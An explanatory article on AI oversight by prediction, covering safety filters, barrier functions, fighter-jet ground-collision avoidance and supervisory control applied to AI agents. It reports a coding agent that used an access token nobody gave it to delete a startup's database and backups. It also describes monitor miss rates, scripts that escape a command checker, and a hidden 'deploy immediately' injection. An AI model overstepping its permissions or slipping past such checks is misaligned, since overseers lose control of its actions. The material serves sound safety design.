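# Oversight that depends on predicting the AI system being overseen

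## What does it mean to oversee an AI system by predicting it?

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does and stepping in when something has gone wrong or is about to. Reacting is often enough. If a spam filter deletes a genuine message, someone can restore the message the next day and adjust the filter. But reacting fails when the harm is permanent or spreads faster than anyone can respond. The overseer then has to predict what the system will do or what its actions will cause, and a bad prediction can make oversight fail even when everyone is paying attention.

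Much of the theory is older than today's AI and comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes within set limits, and from research on programs that predict one another's moves in games. The practical interest is recent and concerns AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use software on their own, sometimes for hours. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the company's coding agent on its main subscription plans now run with an automated check instead of a person approving each command.

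### A supervisor, a learner and a backup

The *supervisor* is the person, program or institution that watches an AI system and can intervene. The *learner* is the AI system being watched. The name fits even when nobody is training the system any more, because notes in its memory or an update from its vendor can still change its behavior. The learner's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A language model's policy is implicit in billions of numerical weights, so nobody can simply read it off. An *intervention* is anything the supervisor does to change what happens, such as blocking a command, replacing it with another or shutting the learner down.

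Suppose an AI agent administers a company's servers. It installs updates, frees disk space and restarts crashed programs. The company wants to avoid losing the last usable backup of its data, because it can recover from most of the agent's other mistakes as long as one good copy exists.

Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent deleted the company's production database and the attached backups with a single call to its cloud host, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, found an access token on the user's machine with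 permissions for the whole account, and used it. Railway later recovered the data.

The *point of no return* is the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. At the time of the incident, a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately, while users had 48 hours to undo one made through the dashboard. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The agent is as likely as before to send the command, but the point of no return now comes two days later. A supervisor who once had to foresee the deletion can now find it in a log the next morning and still undo it.

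The point of no return can also pass before anything looks wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac note in *Human-AI Safety* (2024) that a car speeding up towards stalled traffic has not hit anything yet, but after a few moments braking can no longer prevent a crash. On the servers, the agent might change how long the company keeps its backups from thirty days to one. No file disappears until that night, when a routine clean-up job deletes every copy except yesterday's. If that copy is corrupt, the company has nothing left to restore. The point of no return is the start of the clean-up job, which may be hours after the agent's action and weeks before anyone needs the backup.

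The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the supervisor has to predict. A horizon of one covers only the immediate result of the next action, which in this case is a changed setting and no damage. Longer horizons are harder to predict because each step starts from the errors of the one before, so a model that is accurate over one step may be useless over twenty.

A *fallback* is an action or plan, independent of the learner, that keeps the system safe starting from the present state. On the servers, it might be to withdraw the agent's credentials and freeze all deletions. Both steps are necessary. The clean-up job does not need the agent, so without the freeze it would still run. The plan works only from some states, because it can protect an existing backup but cannot restore a deleted one. Engineers build fallbacks into safety filters, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate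 Functions* (2026) describes as supervisory schemes that override a controller only when its action would jeopardize safety.

### Three things to predict

People who say that nobody can predict what an AI system will do may mean that nobody knows what its actions will lead to, which actions it will choose, or what it will be like after the next round of training. Most confusion on the subject comes from treating these as one problem. Each kind of prediction requires a different model, and a supervisor can have one without the others.

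A *world model* predicts what a given action will do to the environment. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) frames this as predicting the next state from the current state x and an action a. A probabilistic world model gives P(next state | x, a), the probability of each possible next state. On the servers, it would predict which storage volume a particular delete command would remove, and whether any backups would go with it. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, as the founder, Jeremy Crane, pointed out in remarks covered by TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A supervisor who knew the exact command in advance but believed the backups were somewhere else might well have allowed it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns more generally that an inaccurate prediction of the future can make an unsafe action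 look acceptable.

Software is a fairly easy environment for world models. Chu and colleagues observe that its transitions are largely deterministic, and that one can check a prediction by running the program and comparing the result. The difficulty is that the same command may do different things depending on permissions and error codes. A test copy of the servers can therefore stand in for a world model, as long as the copy matches the original.

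The learner may also plan with its own world model, which may differ from the supervisor's. Abdelwahab remarks that an agent often misunderstands the difference between a "production" system, which customers depend on, and a "staging" system, which is used for tests. To predict such a mistake, the supervisor has to know both how the servers work and what the agent believes about them.

The *policy model* predicts which actions the agent will choose. Suppose that an agent managing servers finds the disk full at three in the morning. It could compress some logs, wake an engineer or delete old backups. A perfect simulation of the servers would show the supervisor what each choice leads to, but not which one the agent will choose. For this reason, Chu and colleagues keep the policy outside the world model in their notation.

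Researchers have long studied policy models under the name of agent modelling or opponent modelling. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys this work. In its terms, a model of another agent takes some part of the interaction history, H, and returns a prediction, such as P(a | H), the probability that the agent's next action is a. The difficulty depends on the agent. The simplest kind responds only to its latest observation, so the supervisor can ignore the rest of H. A language-model agent may respond to a sentence it read hours earlier, and it may act differently on two occasions that look the same. Even for an agent that works like a small machine with a finite list of internal states, Albrecht and Stone report that learning the machine from its behaviour is NP-complete, meaning that nobody has a fast general method for it. Even a list of the commands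 the agent has permission to run is a very crude policy model, since the next command has to come from the list.

A *change model*, the model people most often leave out, predicts how the learner's policy will change through training, memory or updates. Albrecht and Stone recount that early work on agent modelling assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the complexity of tracking and predicting changes. Later methods allow for some adaptation, but their survey still lists changing behaviour among the field's open problems. Suppose the agent on the servers has so far asked permission before every deletion, and the administrator has always said yes. If the agent records this in its memory, it may stop asking by next month. The vendor may also replace the underlying language model overnight. A policy model fitted to last month's logs can't predict the effect of either change. A change model would predict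 the new policy from the learner's present policy and what it is about to experience or be trained on.

Some arithmetic shows how the three fit together. For a single step, the probability of losing the backup is

P(loss) = Σ P(a | H) × P(loss | x, a),

where the sum runs over every action a that the agent might take. The factor P(a | H) comes from the policy model and P(loss | x, a) from the world model. Take some invented figures. The agent has a 2 percent chance of deleting a certain volume, there is a 50 percent chance that the volume holds the last backup, and no other action poses a danger. The risk is then 1 percent. An engineer who inspects the storage system can turn the 50 percent into a plain yes or no, but will learn nothing about the 2 percent. Now suppose that an update makes the agent five times as ready to delete things. The true risk rises to 5 percent, and a supervisor with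 the old policy model goes on believing that it is 1 percent. Only a change model could have given warning before the update.

Calling a safety product "predictive" does not make clear which of these its makers mean. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), for instance, uses "predictive guardrails" to mean checks that use world models to judge whether the likely consequences of an AI agent's action would break a safety requirement.

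### Misses and false alarms

A supervisor can let a harmful action through, which is a *miss* (a false negative), or stop a harmless one, which is a *false alarm* (a false positive). On the servers, a miss is allowing a deletion that also removes the last backup, and a false alarm might be blocking an attempt to delete log files that nobody needs.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more dangerous actions, and vice versa. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the actions that its coding agent proposes. A quick filter, told to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of a set of dangerous ones from real sessions. Anthropic then added a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. False alarms fell to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent. The dangerous set contained only 52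 actions, so 17 percent is about nine actions, and the true rate could be quite different.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous, a check with the full system's error rates will stop about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, so five out of six alarms will be false.

When the supervisor is a person, this affects safety as well as convenience. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one of the agent's routine requests for approval with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. Anthropic nevertheless advises people to review high-stakes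 changes to production systems themselves. The testers' low refusal rate casts a little doubt on that advice, but people do seem to look harder when there is more to look at. Users of the tool reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a single command.

A supervisor could avoid every miss by stopping everything. Bajcsy and Fisac note that if the only aim were to avoid causing failures, people could simply leave the AI system switched off. On the company's servers, a supervisor that stopped everything would keep the agent from deleting the last backup, but also from installing a security update or making tonight's copy. A miss rate therefore means little without a measure of how much useful work the supervisor lets the agent do.

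### "Oversight" and "control"

Authors disagree about terminology. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures, before or during use, that aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the fact or for a policy and governance function, and "supervision" for control and oversight together. Blocking the delete command would be control, while reading the logs on Monday and cutting back the agent's permissions would be oversight. They insist on the distinction because laws such as the EU AI Act call for human oversight, and a company can point to a "human in the loop" without showing that this person can prevent anything.

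Other writers use "oversight" more broadly. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that human oversight usually refers to people overseeing AI systems while the systems are running. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts as oversight both halting or overriding a single output in real time and slower work, such as watching for gradual changes in a model's behaviour and retraining it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) also includes an "anticipatory" form, in which people limit the permitted actions beforehand.

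The narrow usage is hard to keep up. Manheim and Homewood themselves give the example of an automated factory line with an inspector who rejects faulty products. The inspector oversees the line if the two are separate systems, but is part of the control if they are a single system. Manheim and Homewood also accept that oversight meant to prevent harm must ultimately work through control. "Oversight" here covers both prevention and review.

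The difference in timing matters whatever terms people use. Someone reviewing past actions needs good records but no forecast, while someone who wants to save the backup has to act before the deletion becomes irreversible. For agents whose actions can't be undone, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for ways to intervene in real time, such as a request for confirmation before a high-impact action. Manheim and Homewood warn that even this fails when the harm happens faster than the supervisor can react, and a human supervisor also needs time to understand what is happening. According to TechSpot, the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

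## When can a supervisor keep a learner safe without predicting it?

A supervisor does not need a model of the learner's policy if it sees each action before the action takes effect and can replace it. It then needs to know whether there will still be a way to keep things safe after the action. The risk of losing the backup is P(loss) = Σ P(a | H) × P(loss | x, a), where the learner's policy affects only the first factor. "Loss" must include any loss that the action makes unavoidable later. If the supervisor allows only actions for which the second factor is zero or nearly zero, the total is close to zero whatever the learner's policy is.

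Safety filters work on this principle. The *predictive safety filter* applies it by making a new plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed one in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* for machines that learn by trial and error. Such a learner will certainly propose some bad actions, and nobody can say which.

### How the filter decides

At each time step the learner proposes an input u_L, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The filter takes the current state x(0) and searches for a plan of N inputs, u(0) to u(N−1), that makes

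‖u_L − u(0)‖

as small as possible, subject to

x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) at every step,

x(i) in X and u(i) in U at every step, and

x(N) in S.

The function f is the world model. X is the set of permitted states, such as those in which a car is on the road, and U is the set of inputs that the machine can physically carry out. S is a set of states in which engineers already know how to keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as a car standing still with the brake on. The expression to minimise is the distance between the learner's proposed input and the first input in the plan.

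If some acceptable plan begins with u_L, the distance is zero and the learner's input passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest input that begins an acceptable plan. The machine carries out only the first input of the plan. At the next step the filter measures the state again, receives a new proposal and makes a new plan.

This problem doesn't include the learner's policy, only the proposal it has already chosen, expressed as a number or a short list of numbers. The rest of the plan describes what the filter would do if it had to take over, so the filter doesn't have to predict what the learner will propose next. The learner could be a partly trained neural network, a person with a joystick or a random number generator.

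### Why a safe plan still exists a moment later

A filter is useful only if it can still find a safe plan after each action it approves. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, explain why it always can as long as the model is right. Suppose the filter has found a plan u*(0), u*(1), …, u*(N−1) that leads safely through the states x*(1), x*(2), … to x*(N) in S. The system carries out u*(0) and arrives at x*(1), as predicted. From there, the remaining inputs u*(1) to u*(N−1) still lead safely into S, but the plan is now one input short. By definition, some input keeps the system in S once it is there, so the filter can add that input to the end of the plan.

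The result is a complete and acceptable plan for the new state. The filter may well find a plan closer to the learner's next proposal, but it can always use this one if it doesn't. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so if a plan exists when the filter starts, one exists at all later times.

When the 2018 design finds no new plan of full length, it instead plans over one step fewer, which must succeed because the rest of the old plan is already a solution. If it keeps finding no full-length plan, the horizon shrinks until the machine is in S, where a simpler controller takes over.

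### A car and a wall

In one example, a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The filter decides every half second, and S is the set of states in which the car is stationary. The learner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half second. The car would cover 5.25 m in that time and reach 11 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 m, so the car needs 17.35 m in all. If the wall is 20 m away, the filter allows the acceleration. If the wall is 16 m away, the filter blocks it, even though the car would take well over a second to reach the wall.

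The filter can refuse an input without braking. At 16 m, the nearest acceptable input is a gentler acceleration of about 0.87 m/s². Half a second later, the car is travelling at 10.4 m/s with 10.9 m left, which is just enough to stop. It must now brake as hard as possible, as the filter already planned at 16 m.

The length of the planning horizon also matters, because a horizon that is too short produces false alarms. Accelerating for half a second and then stopping takes 2.7 seconds. If the filter could plan only two seconds ahead, the only plan that ends with the car at rest would be to brake fully from the start, so the filter would brake even on an empty road. Engineers can lengthen the horizon, which takes more computing, or enlarge S so that plans can reach it sooner.

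Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes really give only 4 m/s². At 20 m the filter still allows the acceleration, but the car now needs 5.25 + 11²/(2 × 4) = 20.4 m, and it hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. Checking again after half a second is too late, because by then the car needs 15.1 m to stop and has only 14.75 m.

### What the guarantee requires

The supervisor needs to be able to veto every action before it takes effect. If the veto covers only some actions or comes too late, the supervisor has to predict the learner.

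The filter also needs a fallback from the present state, including the state it is in when somebody switches it on. The argument about shifted plans assumes that a plan already exists, so it doesn't cover a car doing 11 m/s at 10 m from the wall, which has no safe plan to shift.

The last requirement is a sound world model, as the wet road shows. The model can have errors if the filter leaves room for them. A filter designed for the weaker brakes would have refused the acceleration at 20 m, though on a dry road that would have been a false alarm. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 paper describes a more general filter, which plans with its best estimate of the dynamics but makes the limits stricter for each further step into the future, because errors have more time to build up. With the settings from their simulation, the limits have shrunk by 38 percent by the twentieth step. The filter also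 rejects plans that pass through situations where the data leave the model too uncertain. They prove that for any amount of tightening, there is some size of model error that the filter can tolerate. If the errors stay below that size at all times with probability p, the machine stays within its limits at all times with probability at least p.

The supervisor can ignore the policy only if the error bound holds everywhere the policy might lead, which is a demanding condition. A model may be accurate on average and still be wrong about wet roads. How often that matters depends on how often the learner drives on them, and a learner whose training rewards speed could end up favouring the places where the filter is too lenient.

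A filter with a correct f can still fail if it starts from the wrong x(0). Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that filters usually treat the measured state as exact, and that a filter generally cannot guarantee safety if it ignores measurement errors. If a sensor reports 20 m when the wall is 17 m away, the car can hit the wall even though its brakes work. Their filter therefore adds an estimator with a bound on its error, and tightens the limits further by that bound.

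Even when all its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the limits that someone specified. A car that weaves from side to side within its lane satisfies the filter. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint that makes the car settle back onto a reference path, and tests it on a simulated driver changing lanes. Any other behavior people want would need its own constraint or have to come from the learner.

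### Tests on a pendulum and a model car

The 2018 filter was first tested in simulation. The learner had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top or more than 60 degrees backwards. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the learner had to build up a swing. The filter began with only a little data from around the hanging position and improved its model after each attempt. The learner was very crude. It applied full torque one way and then the other, and could learn only when to switch. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of pendulum time, it had the pendulum upright and had broken neither limit. The filter stepped in less often as its model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits. The test is a fair illustration of the method, but the system had just two state variables, an angle and a speed.

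In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a filter on real hardware, a 1:28-scale model car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter made 80 decisions a second and planned 60 steps ahead, or three quarters of a second. S was a region around the centre line in which a simple controller could keep the car on the track. In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick and, partway round, deliberately failed to steer at corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter overrode the steering and throttle and kept the car on the track for the whole lap.

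In the second experiment, the driver was a neural network learning to imitate an expert controller, retraining on new data after each episode. During the first episode it kept trying to cut corners, and the filter intervened repeatedly. By the fourth or fifth episode there were almost no major interventions. Although the network's policy had changed a great deal, the filter did not need a new model of it. This is good evidence for the central claim that the same filter can work with very different learners, including one that is changing.

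The tests are weaker evidence for the mathematical guarantee. Tearle and colleagues let the car exceed the track limits in the calculation, at a penalty, so that the computer would always return an answer. Their S is provably safe only where the track's curvature is constant, and they relied on experience where a bend begins or ends. They also report only a few runs and no failure rate, so the tests show that the filter can work at racing speed but not how often it would fail.

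### When the filter finds no plan

A gust of wind or a patch of oil can push a machine into a state from which no acceptable plan exists. The filter's problem then has no solution, so the machine gets no instructions. In 2021, Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a program that still returns a plan in this case. It first allows the plan to exceed its limits and calculates the smallest total violation possible from the present state. It then picks, among the plans that achieve this minimum, the one whose first input is closest to the learner's.

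By itself this might leave the machine outside its limits indefinitely, because the total violation can stay the same when the plan shifts forward by a step. The method prevents this by making the limits slightly stricter for each step further into the future. The limit on a planned state therefore loosens as that state moves nearer to the present, and the violation shrinks. A second condition draws the end of the plan towards S. Together, the two conditions make the minimum violation fall at every step until it reaches zero, provided that the machine starts within a certain region and nothing else disturbs it.

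In the simulations, a car that was supposed to stay within 2 m of the centre line started from various states outside its limits and returned within them in every run shown. Recovering like this is valuable when the limit is a painted line with room beyond it, but if the limit is a wall, even the smallest violation is a collision.

### Barrier functions, reachability and shields

The predictive filter is one of several designs. Brunke and colleagues divide them by whether engineers work out the safe set beforehand or the filter computes it while running.

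A *control barrier function* is a formula h(x) that is zero or negative in safe states and positive elsewhere, and for which every safe state has some input that keeps the system safe. For a car moving at speed v at distance d from the wall, we can use h = v²/(2 × 5) − d, which is the stopping distance minus the distance available. Full braking holds h constant. If the wall is 20 m away at the start, h after the proposed acceleration would be 12.1 − 14.75 = −2.65, so the filter allows it. If the wall is 16 m away, h would be 12.1 − 10.75 = 1.35, so the filter refuses it. These are the same decisions as before, but the filter now predicts only one step ahead. The formula covers the rest because somebody solved the braking problem in advance, but for most machines nobody knows such a formula.

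*Reachability analysis* calculates the safe set instead of guessing a formula for it. It finds the states from which the system can be steered to stay within its limits despite the worst disturbance the engineers allow for. The calculation grows very quickly with the number of variables. If a computer divides each variable into 100 values, four variables give 100 million combinations, and the six variables in the model of the miniature racing car give a trillion. Wabersich and Zeilinger put the practical limit at three or four variables. A filter that plans from the current state avoids this problem because it never has to describe the whole safe set.

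Neural networks can approximate larger safe sets, but the boundaries they learn may be wrong. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* tested several networks in simulated races, with 100 trials at a time. It distinguishes "false safe" states, which the network wrongly accepts, from "false unsafe" states, which it wrongly rejects, making the car slower than necessary. For three networks trained by reachability methods, the false-safe rate was between 0 and 1.45 percent and the false-unsafe rate between 0.2 and 5.9 percent. Between 99 and 100 percent of trials ended without a collision. The car still crashed occasionally with the network that had no measured false-safe states, so finding none in a sample of states does not guarantee a race without collisions.

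Reinforcement learning researchers often call this kind of filter a *shield*. In a typical shield, the environment is a finite set of states, like the squares of a board game, and a program lists in advance the moves that can never lead to a violation. Predictive shielding replaces this list with plans made as the learner acts, which makes it very similar to the predictive safety filter.

All of these designs need a world model but not a policy model. They differ mainly in whether the hard computation happens before the machine starts or while it runs.

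### A filter that flies

Fighter aircraft have carried a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It addresses a common cause of death among F-16 pilots, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the computer constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with the highest terrain ahead on a stored digital map. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the computer takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back. The fallback is always this same manoeuvre, and the computer starts it at the last moment when it would still work.

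This calculation doesn't depend on what the pilot intends or whether the pilot is awake. The designers did study pilots' behaviour, to keep false alarms down. In test flights, pilots diving at the ground did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, by which point a pilot in control would already have pulled up. This gave the design a crude policy model, but protection against hitting the ground depends on the world model alone. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns the same idea into a formal test, in which an intervention counts as nuisance-free only if at least one control reaches its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler recovery would have been enough, the system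 acted too soon.

The F-16 had six different warning systems before Auto GCAS, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots treated them as false alarms and ignored them or switched them off. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the US aviation regulator, likewise reports that the automatic system greatly reduced crashes into the ground in fighters where manual systems had failed to do so.

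The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have a stake in the system, and counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, but some cases leave little doubt. In one described by Air Combat Command, an instructor watched a student pass out in a dive, less than four seconds from impact, and the F-16 rolled upright and climbed away by itself. The US Air Force is still extending the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it to two more types of aircraft.

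The system also shows why the veto has to be complete. An early test version let the pilot override the recovery at any time. Mark Skoog, quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, said that even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. Pilots can still switch the production system off, which is a reasonable concession, but the guarantee doesn't hold while it is off.

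Terrain is an unusually easy hazard to avoid because it is mapped and does not move. To avoid other aircraft, which is harder, the same laboratory developed a companion system with nine escape manoeuvres instead of one, in which the aircraft exchange signals to coordinate their paths. A fallback that is safe against one danger can cause another, so the engineers also had to make sure that pulling up from the ground would not put an aircraft in another's path, and that dodging another aircraft would not send it into the ground.

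### Why software agents are harder

A veto seems easy to build for an AI agent that manages servers, since the company can route every command through a checking program. It is much harder to find a safe state comparable to the stationary car. The fallback in the earlier example was to withdraw the agent's credentials and freeze all deletions. Suppose the disk has 200 GB free and customers add 10 GB an hour. After 20 hours the disk is full and the database stops accepting orders, so the fallback works only if an engineer intervenes before then.

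The state is also hard to write down. It includes files, permissions, scheduled jobs and whatever other people are doing on the same machines, and reachability analysis is already difficult when the state is just five or six numbers. Planning from the current state would help, as it does for cars, but it requires a model of all those things for the full length of the plan. The server's other users are not predictable enough for that, though its own software may be.

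Finding the "closest" safe action is also harder for a software agent than for a car. The car's filter can reduce an acceleration of 2 m/s² to 0.87 m/s², but commands have no comparable scale. Two delete commands may differ by a single letter, with one removing an old log and the other the last backup. A filter for a software agent can therefore allow a command, refuse it or ask somebody, but it can rarely replace it with a milder one.

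The veto is also less complete than it looked. One command can install a script that runs every night and issues a thousand commands of its own. Unless those also pass through the checking program, the only chance to stop them is when the agent installs the script, and the checking program then has to predict everything the script will do. The shortened backup period in the earlier example was a case of this, because the clean-up job did the damage.

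Some harms have no fallback. If the agent posts a password on a public website, deleting the post an hour later does not make the password secret again. The filter has to block the post before it goes out, which means recognising that a piece of text is a password. Other harms are difficult to state as constraints. A program can't check that no customer has been misled the way it can check that at least one intact backup exists.

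Unlike the designers of cars and aircraft, engineers overseeing an agent can change its environment. If the company copies its backups every night to a storage account the agent cannot reach, an intact copy will survive whatever the agent does. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives similar protection until it expires. The company then needs neither a policy model nor much of a world model to protect the backup, but it has to be right about what the agent can reach, as the token at PocketOS showed.

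## When must a supervisor predict what the learner will do next?

A supervisor that can refuse every action before it takes effect does not have to predict the learner. Many supervisors are in a weaker position. Some actions may bypass the check, a human reviewer may object only after the damage is done, or there may be more actions than anyone can review. Harm can also build up over several steps that each look harmless.

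A supervisor in this position can still do without a forecast if it assumes that the learner will take the worst action available to it. The supervisor then needs to know which actions are possible, but not which one the learner will choose. However, it will raise a great many false alarms. Prediction becomes necessary when the worst-case assumption would block so much useful work that nobody would accept it, or when even the most cautious supervisor could not guarantee safety.

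### Events that nobody can block

Engineers developed the worst-case approach in the 1980s for factories and communication networks, under the name *supervisory control theory*. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe a system that moves from state to state through separate events, such as a machine finishing a job. The supervisor watches these events and can forbid the *controllable* ones, but not the *uncontrollable* ones, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet.

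Let L be the set of all event sequences that can physically happen, including unfinished ones. Let K be the set of sequences that the engineers want to permit, again with unfinished ones included, and Σu the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly K when

KΣu ∩ L ⊆ K.

In words, if an uncontrollable event could follow a permitted sequence, the sequence with that event added must also be permitted. Ramadge and Wonham call a set K with this property *controllable*.

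*Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) gives a small example of a robot that can slip from state 4 into a dangerous state 6. The supervisor cannot block the slip, so a rule that forbids only the move from 4 to 6 is useless. The supervisor has to keep the robot out of state 4.

A program can find what a supervisor can permit by working backwards from the forbidden states. It removes those states, then removes any state from which a single uncontrollable event leads to a removed one, or from which the system can no longer finish its task. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states give the largest range of behaviour that a supervisor can guarantee.

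Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the result with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one, which lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive solution is to let either animal leave first and then shut the other in its starting room. The supervisor doesn't need to know whether the cat will use the door that can't be shut, because the mouse is never out when the cat could reach it.

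Whether the nightly clean-up job on the company's servers is controllable depends on what the engineers have built. If the supervisor can freeze deletions, it can let the agent shorten the backup period and stop the job later. Otherwise, it has to refuse the change, just as the robot's supervisor has to keep the robot out of state 4.

The same goes for the agent's own commands. A command is controllable if it passes through the checking program, but not if it comes from a script that the agent installed earlier and that runs outside that program. The theory then treats the agent like a machine that may break down at any moment, so if the script could delete the last backup, the supervisor must plan as if it will.

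Sometimes a supervisor has no action it can safely permit. *Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Moulton, Marasco and Rudie, 2020) describes a simplified airspace in which aircraft circle an airfield, and no two may occupy the same section. The controller can hold up an arriving aircraft for at most one action, and neighbouring controllers decide when to send the next one. Three arrivals in quick succession through the same corner force two aircraft into one section, so no supervisor can guarantee that the rules will hold. Moulton and colleagues restricted the neighbours instead of trying to predict them, requiring a gap of five actions between arrivals at the same gate and allowing at most five aircraft at a time. Together with a wider gap between departures, these limits made a safe supervisor possible.

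### An agent that releases software

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents that use tools. Its example is an agent that writes a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a person's approval and deploys the result. The text that the agent reads may contain an attacker's hidden instruction to deploy immediately. The supervisor, a program between the agent and its tools, therefore keeps its own record of events so far and admits a tool call only if the record allows it. It can refuse anything the agent proposes, but the results of tool calls, people's decisions and outside incidents count as uncontrollable.

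When Gu and Zhu computed the supervisor, they found a flaw in the usual way of deploying. Once a rollout has started, it finishes by itself. If an incident makes the company freeze all releases before it finishes, the new version goes live during the freeze, which the rules forbid. An incident can happen at any time, so a safe supervisor would have to refuse every rollout. The remedy is to split the rollout into two phases, so that the supervisor can still refuse the second after the first has begun. As in the airspace example, changing the system removed the need for a forecast.

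Their proof of safety covers every possible sequence of proposals, so it needs no model of the agent. They do find that such a model can help limit refusals. An agent that meets a refusal may try again, and each attempt requires another run of the language model. A supervisor that refuses as little as possible at each step can therefore cause far more refusals in total than a stricter one. In their example, the tests and the security scan can run in either order, and once the tests are over, the agent may ask to deploy too early. Running the scan first is worthwhile only if the probability of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72 percent.

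If that estimate is wrong, the company wastes some computing, but the release is no less safe, because the policy model can only add refusals to those that safety already requires. This is a sound way to use a forecast that nobody fully trusts. It is riskier to use such a forecast to permit what the worst-case rule would forbid, and the size of the error then matters a great deal.

The guarantee depends on the record matching reality. In Gu and Zhu's example, the interface mistakes a command to delete the production database for one that deletes the test copy, so the supervisor would approve it. They consider this interface the part most likely to go wrong in practice. Their supervisor also does not check the content of an action it permits, so an approved patch may still contain a backdoor unless another check finds it.

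### Looking a few steps ahead

Working backwards from every danger requires a complete list of states, which may be too long to compute. Five aircraft in the simplified airspace give about 600,000 states, and the list changes whenever an aircraft enters or leaves. In *Limited lookahead policies in supervisory control of discrete event systems*, Chung, Lafortune and Lin (1992) proposed computing only the near future and recomputing it after every event.

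The supervisor builds a tree of every possible sequence of the next N events. It removes the branches that break a rule, then those from which uncontrollable events could lead to a violation. Of the controllable events that could come next, it permits those that lead to a remaining branch. After each event, it builds a new tree from the new state.

The hard part is deciding how to treat a branch that reaches the edge of the tree without breaking a rule. A *conservative* supervisor forbids it until it is proven safe, while an *optimistic* one permits it until it is proven unsafe.

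The optimistic supervisor never blocks anything that a supervisor with complete knowledge would allow. But it may let the system enter a state from which uncontrollable events lead to a violation just beyond the window. By the time the violation enters the window, the supervisor may have no safe choice left. Chung and colleagues call this a run-time error. In the airspace, an optimistic supervisor might let aircraft occupy two neighbouring sections, leaving the next arrival with nowhere to go.

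The conservative supervisor never gets into this position if it had a safe choice at the start. Its mistakes are false alarms, as when, in an example from Moulton and colleagues, it might keep a waiting aircraft on the ground until every other aircraft has left the area. The predictive safety filter is also conservative in this sense, because its plans must end in a safe state. *Extension Based Limited Lookahead Supervision of Discrete Event Systems* proposes a middle way, in which the supervisor assumes that anything may happen after the window ends. In some cases this permits more than the conservative rule while keeping the same guarantees.

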